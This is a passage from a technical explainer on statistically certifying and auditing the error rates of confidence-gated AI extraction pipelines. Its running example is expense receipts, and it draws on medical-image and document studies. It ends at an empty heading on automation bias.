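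Reviewing 299 receipts at $0.50 each costs about $150, and reviewing 2,995 costs about $1,500. Even the stricter claim, an error rate of at most 0.1%, allows up to 90 wrong payments a day among 90,000 accepted receipts.

The operator can still make the claim if the sample contains an error, but needs more receipts to support it. "At most 1%" takes 473 receipts with one error and 628 with two. The operator has to set the sample size in advance, because extending the sample after a bad result makes it more likely that the gate passes by luck. The land-records gate in Bangladesh had 19 errors in 2,702 passed pages. If the pages count as independent, the same method gives an upper limit of about 1.0% on its error rate at 95% confidence.

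Failing the zero-error test doesn't show that a gate's error rate is above 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 receipts has only a 22% chance of containing no errors, so the gate would usually fail.

The result also depends on how reliably the clerks spot errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for events before trusting a report of zero. If clerks overlook one wrong receipt in five, 299 apparently clean receipts support only the claim that at most 1.25% of receipts are wrong.

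### Learn-then-Test

The zero-error bound applies to a gate whose threshold is already fixed. Operators usually want to choose the threshold with the same labelled receipts. The obvious method, picking the most permissive threshold whose measured error rate is within the limit, tends to select one that did well by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this method with 200 labelled cases and a 5% limit. The error rate among accepted new cases exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

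Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that corrects for this. For a gate, it has four steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each candidate, count the labelled images it accepts and the wrong answers among them, and calculate an upper bound on its accepted error rate.
3. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of candidates, since each one is another chance to pass by luck.
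4. Among the candidates whose bound is within the limit, use the one that accepts the most images.

The second step can use a chance instead of a bound. If a candidate accepts *n* labelled images and gets *k* wrong, and the limit is α, the chance of so few errors at a true rate of exactly α is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of *n*. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, as in the zero-error calculation. The upper bound is within the limit exactly when this chance is small enough. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of candidates. With 5% in total and five candidates, each one must reach 1%.

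Suppose the company labels 2,000 random receipts, sets a 2% limit, and finds errors in the same proportions as in the earlier table of coverage and silent errors.

| Coverage | Accepted receipts in the sample | Errors found | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 2% | Passes at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 60 | 99.9% | No |
| 90% | 1,800 | 24 | 2.1% | No |
| 80% | 1,600 | 12 | Under 0.01% | Yes |
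| 70% | 1,400 | 9 | Under 0.01% | Yes |
| 60% | 1,200 | 7 | Under 0.01% | Yes |

The procedure certifies 80% coverage. At 90% coverage, the gate's true error rate is 1.33%, which is within the limit, but 2,000 labels aren't enough to show this after the correction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a method that lets each test use the full 5% instead of dividing it among the candidates. The operator tests the candidate thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to most permissive, and stops at the first failure. In the table, the thresholds for 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage pass and the one for 100% fails, so this method certifies 90%. However, 80% coverage had a lower combined cost of errors and reviews, so 90% isn't necessarily the best choice.

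The number of labelled cases needed also depends on the formula for the bound. Zhou and Wang compared the exact binomial formula above with Hoeffding's inequality, which is also valid and more general. With 200 labelled cases, 200 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, the exact formula can certify a 5% limit after 149 accepted cases without an error. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,520 such cases, so it can't certify a 5% limit with 200 labels, even for a perfect detector.

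### What the certificate promises

The procedure guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average error rate among accepted future images is within the limit. The 5% chance of failure comes from randomness in which images are sampled for labelling. If many companies followed the procedure, up to one in twenty could end up with a threshold that lets the error rate exceed the limit, and they couldn't tell from their labels alone that this had happened.

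The certificate guarantees nothing about any single receipt, because the limit applies to the average over all accepted ones.

The 2% limit doesn't guarantee anything about any one type of receipt either. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives an example of a method that meets a 90% guarantee by always being right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. Likewise, if ferry tickets made up 1.4% of the accepted receipts, the pipeline could get every one of them wrong and still meet its limit.

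An operator can certify each type separately, but this takes many more labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of accepted examples each group needs for an 80% chance of certification. The table assumes an error limit of 10%, a true error rate of 5%, and 95% confidence that all the certificates hold at once.

| Groups | Labelled examples per group | Total |
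|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of examples needed per group grows slowly as groups are added, so the total rises mainly because there are more groups. The gap between the true error rate and the limit has a much larger effect on the number per group. With 50 groups and a true rate of 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407 examples. A gate that only just meets its limit may therefore be impossible to certify on a realistic budget.

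Error limits are hardest to certify for rare types of receipt. For ferry tickets, certifying a 2% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 149 accepted examples without an error. Ferry tickets make up only 1.4% of receipts, so a random sample would have to contain more than 10,600 receipts to include that many.

Merging small groups reduces the number of labels needed, but a certificate for "ferry tickets and hotel bills" doesn't guarantee an error rate for ferry tickets alone. In one dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, certified coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points when Priye and colleagues allowed only merges that kept related categories together. Much of the coverage gained by merging therefore came from groups that would mean little to an operator.

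### What labels can certify on medical images

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how much coverage Learn-then-Test could certify for answers about medical images. They tested nine confidence estimators on five open models. Two estimators used token probabilities, three used the model's answers to further questions, and four were probes trained on everyday photos. The three benchmarks were SLAKE, with 2,094 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans; GMAI-MMBench, with 21,748 multiple-choice questions from many medical fields; and PATH-VQA, with 6,111 questions about tissue images. They used half of each benchmark for labels and the other half for testing.

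The researchers first pooled the answers from all five models and applied a single threshold to them. At a 20% error limit, the best certificate covered 11.5% of the answers on SLAKE and 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench. On PATH-VQA, no estimator could certify any answers.

Pooled results look worse than those a hospital running one good model would get, because a pooled threshold has to work for accuracies from 31% to 72%, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows results for single models on SLAKE. Columns three and four use the best of four estimators without medical training. The last column uses a probe retrained on medical questions and gives the average over five samples of labels.

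| Model | Accuracy | Certified coverage, 20% limit | Certified coverage, 10% limit | Retrained probe, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% | 26.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% | 23.2% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% | 0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three most accurate models reached 47.8% to 54.6% without retraining. These figures are slightly optimistic because choosing the best of four estimators after seeing the results can favor one that did well by chance. An operator who chose an estimator this way would have to correct for that choice as well as for the choice of threshold.

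The tests rarely certified stricter limits. At 10%, none of the 77 main pooled tests produced a certificate, though tests of a few single models did. At 5%, none of 462 tests produced one, pooled or not.

These limits don't carry over directly to receipts, because the medical models got at least 28% of the questions wrong and the receipt model gets 3% wrong. In the sample of 2,000 receipts with 60 errors, a 5% limit could be certified even if the gate accepted every receipt. Certifying a limit of 1% or 0.1% is harder.

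### How to spend 1,000 labels

A hospital with 1,000 labelled questions can use all of them to choose a threshold, or use some to retrain the confidence estimator first. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared these options on SLAKE with the probe from *Grounded or Guessing?*, which learns from the difference between a real image and a black one. Using all 1,000 labels to choose the threshold gave a pooled certificate that covered 6.8% of answers. Using half to retrain the probe and the other half to choose the threshold raised coverage to 37.6%. The best estimator without retraining covered 11.3%.

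It is sometimes better to use all the labels to set the threshold than to use some for retraining. With 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B had a certified coverage of 48.7% when all of them were used to set the threshold and 5.1% when half were used for retraining. The original probe already ranked this model's answers well, so the extra labels helped more with certification. With 250 labels or fewer, neither option produced a pooled certificate.

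An operator can't use the same labels to retrain the probe and to certify the threshold, because the new probe has already learned from them. So the operator has to divide the labeling budget between the two tasks.

Without labels, a site can only guess a threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 with two of the probes. At least one answer passed in 28 cases, and in 12 of those the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 20% limit. In the worst case, 72.3% of the accepted answers were wrong, although only 1.5% of that model's answers passed the threshold.

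Labels without a statistical bound weren't enough either. When the threshold was chosen by measured error rate alone, the test error exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With the certified threshold, the test error exceeded 20% in 1 of 210 cases, reaching 20.3%.

### Counting independent cases

All these calculations require independent cases, and counting related answers separately can make a certificate invalid. Each SLAKE question had five answers, one from each model, and several models tended to get the same hard questions wrong. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated every answer as independent, one probe's certificate covered 26.9% of answers. Treating each question as one case instead reduced coverage to 6.0%. The larger certificate failed on the test half, with a 20.9% error rate averaged over questions.

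Even questions aren't fully independent, because SLAKE asks about 12 questions per image. The certificates above therefore apply to new questions about the same images. For new images, the 11.5% fell to zero and the retrained probe's 37.6% fell to 30.6%.

A blurred photo of a receipt may likewise cause the model to misread the merchant, date and total together, so ten fields from one receipt are much weaker evidence than ten receipts. The operator should count receipts rather than fields, and be careful with batches from the same taxi firm or employee, because their errors may also be related.

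### Why AUROC and calibration error miss certified coverage

On GMAI-MMBench, the estimator with the highest AUROC (0.627) certified 2.1% of answers. Average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over alternative words, had nearly the same AUROC (0.625) but certified 7.1%.

AUROC counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, including pairs far below any threshold the gate would use. Certified coverage depends on the answers with the highest confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and two scores sort them from most to least confident:

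- Score A puts 100 wrong answers first, then all 600 right ones, then the other 300 wrong ones.
- Score B puts 300 right answers first, then 200 wrong, 300 right and 200 wrong.

Scores A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. With a 5% error limit, a pipeline using score A can't accept any answers, because the error rate never falls below 14%. A pipeline using score B can accept the top 300 answers without an error.

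A score can also be well calibrated without identifying a group of very reliable answers, as with the model that reported 90% for every receipt. On SLAKE, the estimator with the lowest calibration error (3.1 percentage points) certified 7.6% of answers, while the two based on token probabilities certified 11.5%.

Confidence scores with similar AUROCs can differ in certified coverage. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the question alone, without the image, the answer or the model's activations. Its AUROC on SLAKE was 0.786, higher than the original probe's 0.695, because some kinds of question are easier than others. On GMAI-MMBench, combining this classifier with the original probe gave an AUROC of 0.705, close to the retrained probe's 0.723, but the combination's certified coverage was zero, compared with 9.3% for the retrained probe. Operators choosing between confidence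 scores should therefore compare certified coverage at the limit their pipeline will use.

### When the images change

The guarantee assumes that future images are like the labelled ones. More precisely, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example of a system calibrated on morning photos and used in the afternoon, when the light is different and more people are out eating lunch.

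If only the mix of images changes, the operator can reweight the old labels. Suppose ferry tickets rise from 1.4% to 14% of receipts in the summer. Each labelled ferry ticket should then count ten times, and every other receipt about 0.87 times. This makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted receipts now have a large effect on it. By the usual formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each receipt, the 2,000 labels give only about as much precision as 930 equally weighted ones.

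Priye and colleagues tested reweighting on a system that sorts requests to a virtual assistant. When they raised the share of requests it wasn't built to handle to 30%, the error rate among accepted requests rose to 24.7%. Reweighting with the exact shares lowered it to 6.5%, but with only 45.5% coverage.

Reweighting can't help when the images stay the same but the errors change. This could happen to the receipt pipeline if the provider updated the model, since the old results don't show which receipts the new version misreads. When Priye and colleagues simulated this kind of change, fresh labels brought the error rate back to the target, but coverage roughly halved. When they made the change twice as severe, the gate accepted nothing.

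It also can't help with types that are missing from the labelled sample. Zhou and Wang chose certified thresholds on three groups of simulated cases and tested them on three others. The thresholds broke their limits in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with a permitted rate of 10%. When both samples included all six groups, the thresholds broke their limits in at most 1% of trials.

In a test of a detector of AI-generated images, such failures came from hard generators that were not used to set the threshold. Zhou and Wang chose the threshold using real photos and fakes from four generators, then tested it on fakes from three new ones. At a 20% error limit, the certified threshold never failed when at most one of the three hardest generators was new, but it failed in 21% of trials when two were new and in every trial when all three were. Using the strictest threshold that any one group required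 made failures rare in the simulated cases, but at a 10% limit it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

### VERDICT and the 120 labelled fields

*VERDICT*, published in October 2026, shows how a document gate can fail on unfamiliar forms while its confidence scores stay high. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values, and a small Qwen model marks where each one appears on the page. A classifier then gives one confidence score for the value and another for the location. The classifier was trained on invoices and other business documents, then tested on shareholding notices and foreign-agent registration forms.

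At a threshold of 0.90, 95.9% of the accepted locations were right on familiar kinds of document. On the shareholding notices, the same threshold still accepted 54% of the fields, but only 66.8% of their locations were right. A stricter threshold would not have helped, since 68.4% were right at a threshold of 0.50. On the registration forms, 74.5% of the accepted locations were right at 0.90.

Confidence in the values was more reliable on one of the new forms. At a confidence threshold of 0.90, 94.5% of accepted values were right on familiar documents, 81.9% on the shareholding notices and 97.7% on the registration forms. But coverage fell from 45% to 16% on the registration forms. On the shareholding notices, accepting every value would have given 77.2% accuracy, so the threshold added only 4.7 percentage points.

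The model's activations still contained useful information on the new forms, but a simple classifier trained on familiar documents could no longer use it. Its AUROC for locations on the shareholding notices was 0.493, about chance. The same kind of classifier trained on labelled shareholding notices reached 0.911 from the same activations. Without new labels, a simpler score worked better than the full system, with an AUROC of 0.778 compared with 0.636. That score combined token probabilities with a check that a text-recognition program found the value in the marked place.

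About 120 labelled fields were enough to repair much of the ranking for locations. The developers continued training the original classifier on them, with these results:

| New form | Labelled fields | Location AUROC before | After | Value AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholding notices | 117 | 0.641 | 0.905 | 0.605 | 0.799 |
| Registration forms | 124 | 0.675 | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.745 |

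On the registration forms, the labels made the value score worse. This score matters more for an expense system, because the payment depends on the value, not on where it appears on the page.

The 120 fields also improve the ranking, but they don't guarantee an error rate. The operator still has to choose a new threshold and needs fresh labels to certify it. Even 120 independent accepted fields with no errors would only support a claim that the error rate is at most 2.5%. The 117 fields came from ten documents, and ten documents with no errors would only support a claim of at most 26%. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a study of medical models on corrupted and mismatched inputs, also reports better ranking. A small classifier adapted with fewer than 500 labelled samples had an AUROC up to 6 to 8 points higher than entropy-based scores.

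The receipt company should therefore treat its certificate as valid only for one model version, one prompt and one mix of receipts. If any of them changes, it needs a new sample, and until that sample has been checked, the error rate at the old threshold is not guaranteed. Checking 2,000 receipts costs $1,000 and takes about 33 hours of clerks' time. The company receives that many in half an hour, but a sample from one lunchtime would contain too many restaurant bills and too few hotel bills, so it should spread the sample over at least a week.

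## How are errors found after they have passed through?

A certified error limit can stop holding after launch, so the operator has to keep checking the receipts that the gate accepts for errors. Complaints reveal a few errors, but an employee who receives five dollars too much has little reason to complain.

### Why the review queue doesn't show them

In the receipt example, clerks check the 10,000 flagged receipts each day and find 1,800 errors. They would find the same 1,800 whether the 90,000 accepted receipts contained 1,200 errors or 12,000. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what such partial checking establishes. The clerks have confirmed 8,200 right answers, and nobody has checked the accepted receipts, so the accuracy over all 100,000 could be anything from 8.2%, if every accepted receipt is wrong, to 98.2%, if every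 one is right.

Trends in the queue can also mislead. Suppose an update gives the model high confidence in 500 wrong answers a day that used to get low confidence. Silent errors rise from 1,200 to 1,700 a day, but the model appears to have improved because clerks now find 1,300 errors instead of 1,800.

### A random audit of accepted receipts

A random audit avoids this problem because every accepted receipt has the same chance of selection, however confident the model was. Suppose clerks check 1,000 of the 90,000 accepted receipts each day, at a cost of $500. If 1.33% of accepted receipts have errors, the clerks should find about 13. If they find 13, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.7% to 2.2%, or roughly 620 to 2,000 silent errors a day. Five days of audits should find about 67 errors in 5,000 receipts, which narrows the interval to between 1.0% and 1.7%.

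The daily count varies by chance. Even when the error rate hasn't changed, the audit finds 20 or more errors on about one day in twenty. An operator who investigates every such day would notice a doubling of the error rate on the first day more than nine times out of ten. A rise to 1.8% is harder to notice, because 18 errors in a day is not unusual.

A running total can catch these smaller changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends this method, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, for slow changes in hospital images, which tend to be missed by checks on separate time windows. For the audit, the operator could subtract 15.5 from each day's error count and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero. At 13 errors a day, the total keeps falling back to zero, while at 18 it grows by about 2.5 a day until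 it passes an alarm level.

Clerks should also check some of the sampled purchases against card records, since the values extracted from a fake receipt match its photo.

### Faults that affect one receipt in a thousand

Suppose a software change makes the pipeline drop the decimal point on receipts from one taxi firm, and this affects 0.1% of accepted receipts, or 90 a day. An audit of 1,000 would contain one of them on average, but the chance that it contains none is

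0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

That day's audit therefore misses the fault about 37% of the time. The chance of missing it three days in a row is 5%, and by then the company has made 270 wrong payments.

The auditors may not discover the fault from one case, because it only raises the day's count from 13 errors to 14, which nobody would notice. They should record the merchant and the type of each error, so that a second missing decimal point from the same merchant stands out.

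### Spending a fixed audit budget

Most receipts in a random audit are ones the model was almost certain to get right. The operator can instead check more of the doubtful ones, as long as the estimate corrects for this. In the earlier table of coverage and errors, the 10,000 least certain of the accepted receipts contain 600 errors, and so do the other 80,000. An audit of 1,000 might then give these results:

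| Accepted receipts | Number | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less certain | 10,000 | 250 | 15 | 600 |
| More certain | 80,000 | 750 | 6 | 640 |
| Total | 90,000 | 1,000 | 21 | 1,240 |

Scaling each group up to its real size gives 1,240 errors, an error rate of 1.4%, compared with the raw rate of 2.1% (21 errors in 1,000). This works even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, since they only sort the receipts into groups.

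The gain is modest, since this audit is about as precise as a random audit of 1,240 receipts. Dividing it evenly, with 500 receipts from each group, would make it no more precise than a random sample of 1,000. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues on text questions, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when 200 checks were split equally among confidence groups and 2.5 when they were split in proportion to group size. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points by the usual formula.

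Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested weighted audits on 33,403 wildlife camera records from Kenya. Their method gives each group a share of the audit in proportion to

number of unchecked records × √(*e* × (1 − *e*))

where *e* is the group's predicted error rate. It reserves 30% of the effort for random sampling, in case the predictions are wrong. To estimate the share of wrong species labels to within two percentage points, it needed a median of 603 checks, compared with 814 for random sampling with the same statistical method. An older method that chose records in proportion to their predicted chance of error usually needed more than 5,000. Part of that difference comes from how the older method calculates its interval. But concentrating on suspicious records also has a cost, because an unexpected error among the rarely checked ones receives a very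 large weight.

Lin and colleagues use intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks them, so the auditor can stop sampling as soon as the estimate is precise enough. The sample sizes in the previous section, by contrast, had to be fixed in advance.

Their data also show why an audit should consider how much each error matters. Landowners in such schemes receive payments based partly on a diversity score. Errors in the submitted labels inflated this score by 65%, from 4.94 to 8.16. Labelling a cow as a lion raises the score by adding a rare species, but confusing two common antelopes changes it little. An audit of receipts would likewise check a larger share of the $900 hotel bills than of the bus tickets.

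Weighted sampling finds a rare fault faster only if the fault falls in a group that the operator has chosen to sample more heavily. If all 90 receipts with missing decimal points were among 1,000 taxi receipts, checking 30 of the taxi receipts at random would find at least one faulty receipt 94% of the time.

Operators can also add images with known answers to the stream. For example, they might collect 500 receipts whose correct values clerks have already confirmed, send them through the whole pipeline every day, and block the resulting payments. This needs no new labels. Because the images stay the same, a drop in accuracy can't come from a different sample of receipts, although some answers will vary between runs even if the model hasn't changed. The check can detect a changed model, an altered prompt or a worker process that loses photos, but it would miss problems with a new kind of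 receipt that isn't in the set, so operators still need the random audit.

A second model is a poor substitute for the human auditor. If a judge model accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *a* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *q* overall, the true accuracy is

(*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

People still have to label examples to measure *s* and *a*. On 1,000 questions about images, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Because this gap is small, misjudging *s* by one percentage point shifts the estimated accuracy by about two points, which is more than the receipt gate's accepted error rate. Across 56 pairings of a judge with another model, no judge reduced the number of human labels needed below that of a plain random audit, even if the judge's calls were free and unlimited. On text questions, the judge did so in six of 56 pairings.

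### Correcting totals with prediction-powered inference

An audit can also correct totals that a company calculates from the model's output. Suppose the model's values for the 90,000 accepted receipts add up to $5.4 million, an average of $60. Simply using that figure is risky because misread amounts may not cancel out. Using only the 1,000 audited receipts is unbiased but imprecise, because amounts vary so much. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources:

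corrected average = average model value over unaudited images − average of (model value − true value) over audited images

The 95% interval around it is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / *n* + variance of the model's values / *N*)

where *n* is the number of audited images and *N* the number of others. For the total of these particular receipts, the second term drops out, because the company has a model value for every one of them.

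Suppose the audit shows that the model's values are $0.50 too high on average, and that its errors have a standard deviation of $8. The corrected average is $59.50, and the corrected total is $5,355,000, give or take about $45,000. If the receipt amounts have a standard deviation of $80, a total estimated from the audited receipts alone would be give or take about $446,000.

This precision depends on the errors being moderate in size. If the model had read a $48.20 total as $4,820 on one of the 1,000 audited receipts, that receipt alone would lower the corrected total by about $430,000. If such errors exist but the audit happens to include none, the interval will be too narrow. Sending unusually large amounts to clerks reduces this risk.

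Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on several scientific datasets, including two based on images. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, researchers would need 189 labelled photos with the method and 449 without it. To show that part of the Amazon had lost forest, they would need 21 labelled plots instead of 35. In every test, treating the model's predictions as true gave intervals that missed the right answer.

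The method saves less human labeling when the model predicts poorly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's contribution by a weight. A weight of zero uses only the human labels, and a weight of one gives the original method. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. Choi and colleagues cite later studies which found that choosing the weight can itself add considerable uncertainty when there are few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for estimating how many labels an audit needs. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with weighted sampling, so that people label more of the cases where the predictions are uncertain.

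The audited images have to come from the same mix as the rest. An operator who used the review queue as the labelled sample would correct the accepted receipts for errors typical of flagged receipts, 18% of which are wrong.

### Monitoring without labels

Audits cost money and take time, so many operators watch figures that software can calculate without labels:

- Input drift compares new images with a reference set, for example by their brightness or by the activations they produce in the model.
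- Average confidence is the mean confidence score over a day's images.
- The rejection rate is the share of images that the gate sends to clerks.
- Estimated accuracy is the share of right answers that the confidence scores imply.

These figures cover every image and can reveal an obvious problem within minutes. For example, the rejection rate would jump after the earlier app update that blurred the photos. But three of the four figures depend on the model's confidence. In the earlier example where an update made the model confident about 500 wrong answers, average confidence and estimated accuracy would rise and the rejection rate would fall, so the model would appear to have improved. *FMMO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models, acknowledges this limit of estimating accuracy from confidence. VERDICT's gate showed the same weakness when it accepted wrong locations on unfamiliar forms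 with high confidence.

Input drift can be measured without using the model's confidence, but it often has little to do with errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that practitioners rely on drift even though it correlates only weakly with actual losses in performance.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A detector that used both the images and the model's outputs raised an alarm, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed about the same. For an operator who only wants to know whether errors have increased, this was close to a false alarm. Kore and colleagues see it as a reason to monitor drift, since a hospital can respond to an alarm by testing its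 model again. They also found that averages can hide changes for single diseases. When they simulated a change in the share of male patients, the detector missed every change with samples of 500 images, and with 4,000 it reacted only once the share had risen by 40%. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 images, which the receipt company receives in about an hour.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated detectable changes from harmful ones. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and darkening, and ran them through two classifiers. A monitor of the classifiers' activations raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and a monitor of their outputs in 52%. They then changed the activations only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The activation monitor raised an alarm in all six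 of these harmless cases, and the output monitor in none.

Badea and colleagues found that the shift in average output probability best predicted how much the Brier score worsened. Its average error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average worsening. But when they measured damage by AUROC, or by decisions at a fixed threshold, this signal was less accurate than guessing the average, and an activation signal was the most accurate. A gate depends on ranking and on a threshold, so the Brier result alone is weak support for monitoring a gate this way. The two classifiers were also less accurate than planned, although the main finding held for two more accurate ones.

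*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested monitors on radio signals instead of images. An input-drift detector flagged 43% of the time windows in one harmless setting but only 13% in one where the model's estimates had become much worse. A monitor that directly estimated the model's error caught 96% of harmful changes, with 8% false alarms, after averaging over five windows. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much several predictive models disagree on new data. They report few false alarms on harmless changes, including on hospital records.

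None of these studies tested a vision-language model that extracts values from documents. Together they support auditing more receipts on a day when there is an alarm, but not auditing fewer because there has been no alarm.

### Silent updates by the provider

A provider can change a model without telling its customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 access points to language models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, so they compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour periods and counted only large jumps.

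Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of which affected open models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 access points. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The researchers didn't measure whether any of the changes made answers less accurate, and their prompts contained no images.

The single-letter method was compared with a fixed set of 100 algebra questions, the text equivalent of known-answer images. The letter distinguished deliberately altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.92, and the questions did so with 0.88. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year with the letter and $332 with the questions. However, the letter method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable access points on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection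 in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem of detecting model changes for users who can't see inside the model, and tries to keep the number of queries low.

The single-letter test shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. An operator can run it every hour and, whenever it raises an alarm, send the 500 known receipts through the pipeline. At one cent per model call, each run of the receipts costs $5.

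### Finding rare alterations: the DAISY test

The DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible publishing, tested whether vision models copy text exactly or improve it without flagging the change. Its *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* (2026) compares nine tools on a 317-page Canadian public inquiry report. Each run covered about 70,000 words in 1,404 matched blocks. The two million words in the title are presumably the total over roughly 30 runs.

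The testers first compared the output of Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 with the text stored inside the PDF, and 3.34% of the words differed. Most of the differences were faults in the stored text, such as "COvID" for "COVID" and words split by a hyphen, where Gemini had read the page correctly. An auditor who trusted the stored text would have counted these as Gemini's errors.

Only four real alterations remained. Gemini corrected the typo "theme" to "them" and the grammatical error "came" to "come", changed the spelling of a place name in the Mi'kmaq language, and turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". When the testers added an instruction to copy the text character for character, each of five further runs contained zero to two alterations, none of which affected a person's name or a fact.

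Other tools made more serious changes. Mistral OCR turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" several times in each of its five runs. Marker, a document converter, changed "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven of its runs. Equalify Reflow, which uses Claude to edit each page, changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2" in one of five runs. PaddleOCR-VL dropped digits, turning "11:30" into ":30". ABBYY FineReader, a traditional text-recognition program without a language model, never replaced a word with a more likely one. It lost seven accented or foreign characters, but only one after the testers switched on French.

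To find the alterations, the testers compared every word with the readings of tools that give the same output each time and don't rewrite text. Where those tools agreed and a model's version differed, the testers checked the printed page. A random audit of 1,000 words would have had a 94% chance of missing all four altered words in the 70,000. Running the same model again would have exposed the "Highway 2" error, but not "Portuguese" or "dentist", which appeared in every run.

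A text-recognition program could provide the same kind of second reading for receipts, but the DAISY results don't show how many differences clerks would have to check. Those results come from one cleanly printed report, and the testers left out its tables and any paragraph under 100 characters, which are the parts most like a receipt.

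## Do human reviewers correct the images sent to them?

The calculations so far assume that clerks correct every wrong receipt they open. If they instead correct 80% of the 1,800 wrong receipts the gate sends them each day, they fix 1,440 and approve the other 360. With the 1,200 silent errors among the receipts the gate accepts, the company makes 1,560 wrong payments a day.

After review, the 10,000 flagged receipts still have an error rate of 3.6%, nearly three times the 1.33% among the receipts nobody opened. A random audit should therefore include receipts that a clerk has approved.

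### How reviewer error raises the threshold

Chow's rule put the threshold for review at *c* / *C*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong payment, or 2% for the receipts. If clerks correct only a share *r* of the wrong values, reviewing a receipt with a chance of error *p* saves *p* × *r* × *C* on average, so it is worth its cost only when

*p* > *c* / (*r* × *C*)

At *r* = 80%, the threshold rises to 2.5%. Clerks can also change a right value into a wrong one. If they do this to a share *s* of the right values, the condition becomes

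*p* > (*c* / *C* + *s*) / (*r* + *s*)

| Wrong values corrected | Right values spoiled | Review pays when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 8.2% |

Wrongly changing 1% of the correct values raises the threshold more than missing 20% of the incorrect ones, because nearly all receipts near the threshold are correct.

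Lowering coverage from 90% to 80% sends clerks another 10,000 receipts, which have a 6% error rate. Reviewing them is still worthwhile if clerks correct 80% of the errors and make 1% of the correct values wrong. If clerks make 5% of the correct values wrong, the review costs more than it saves, and the company should return to 90% coverage.

### Automation bias

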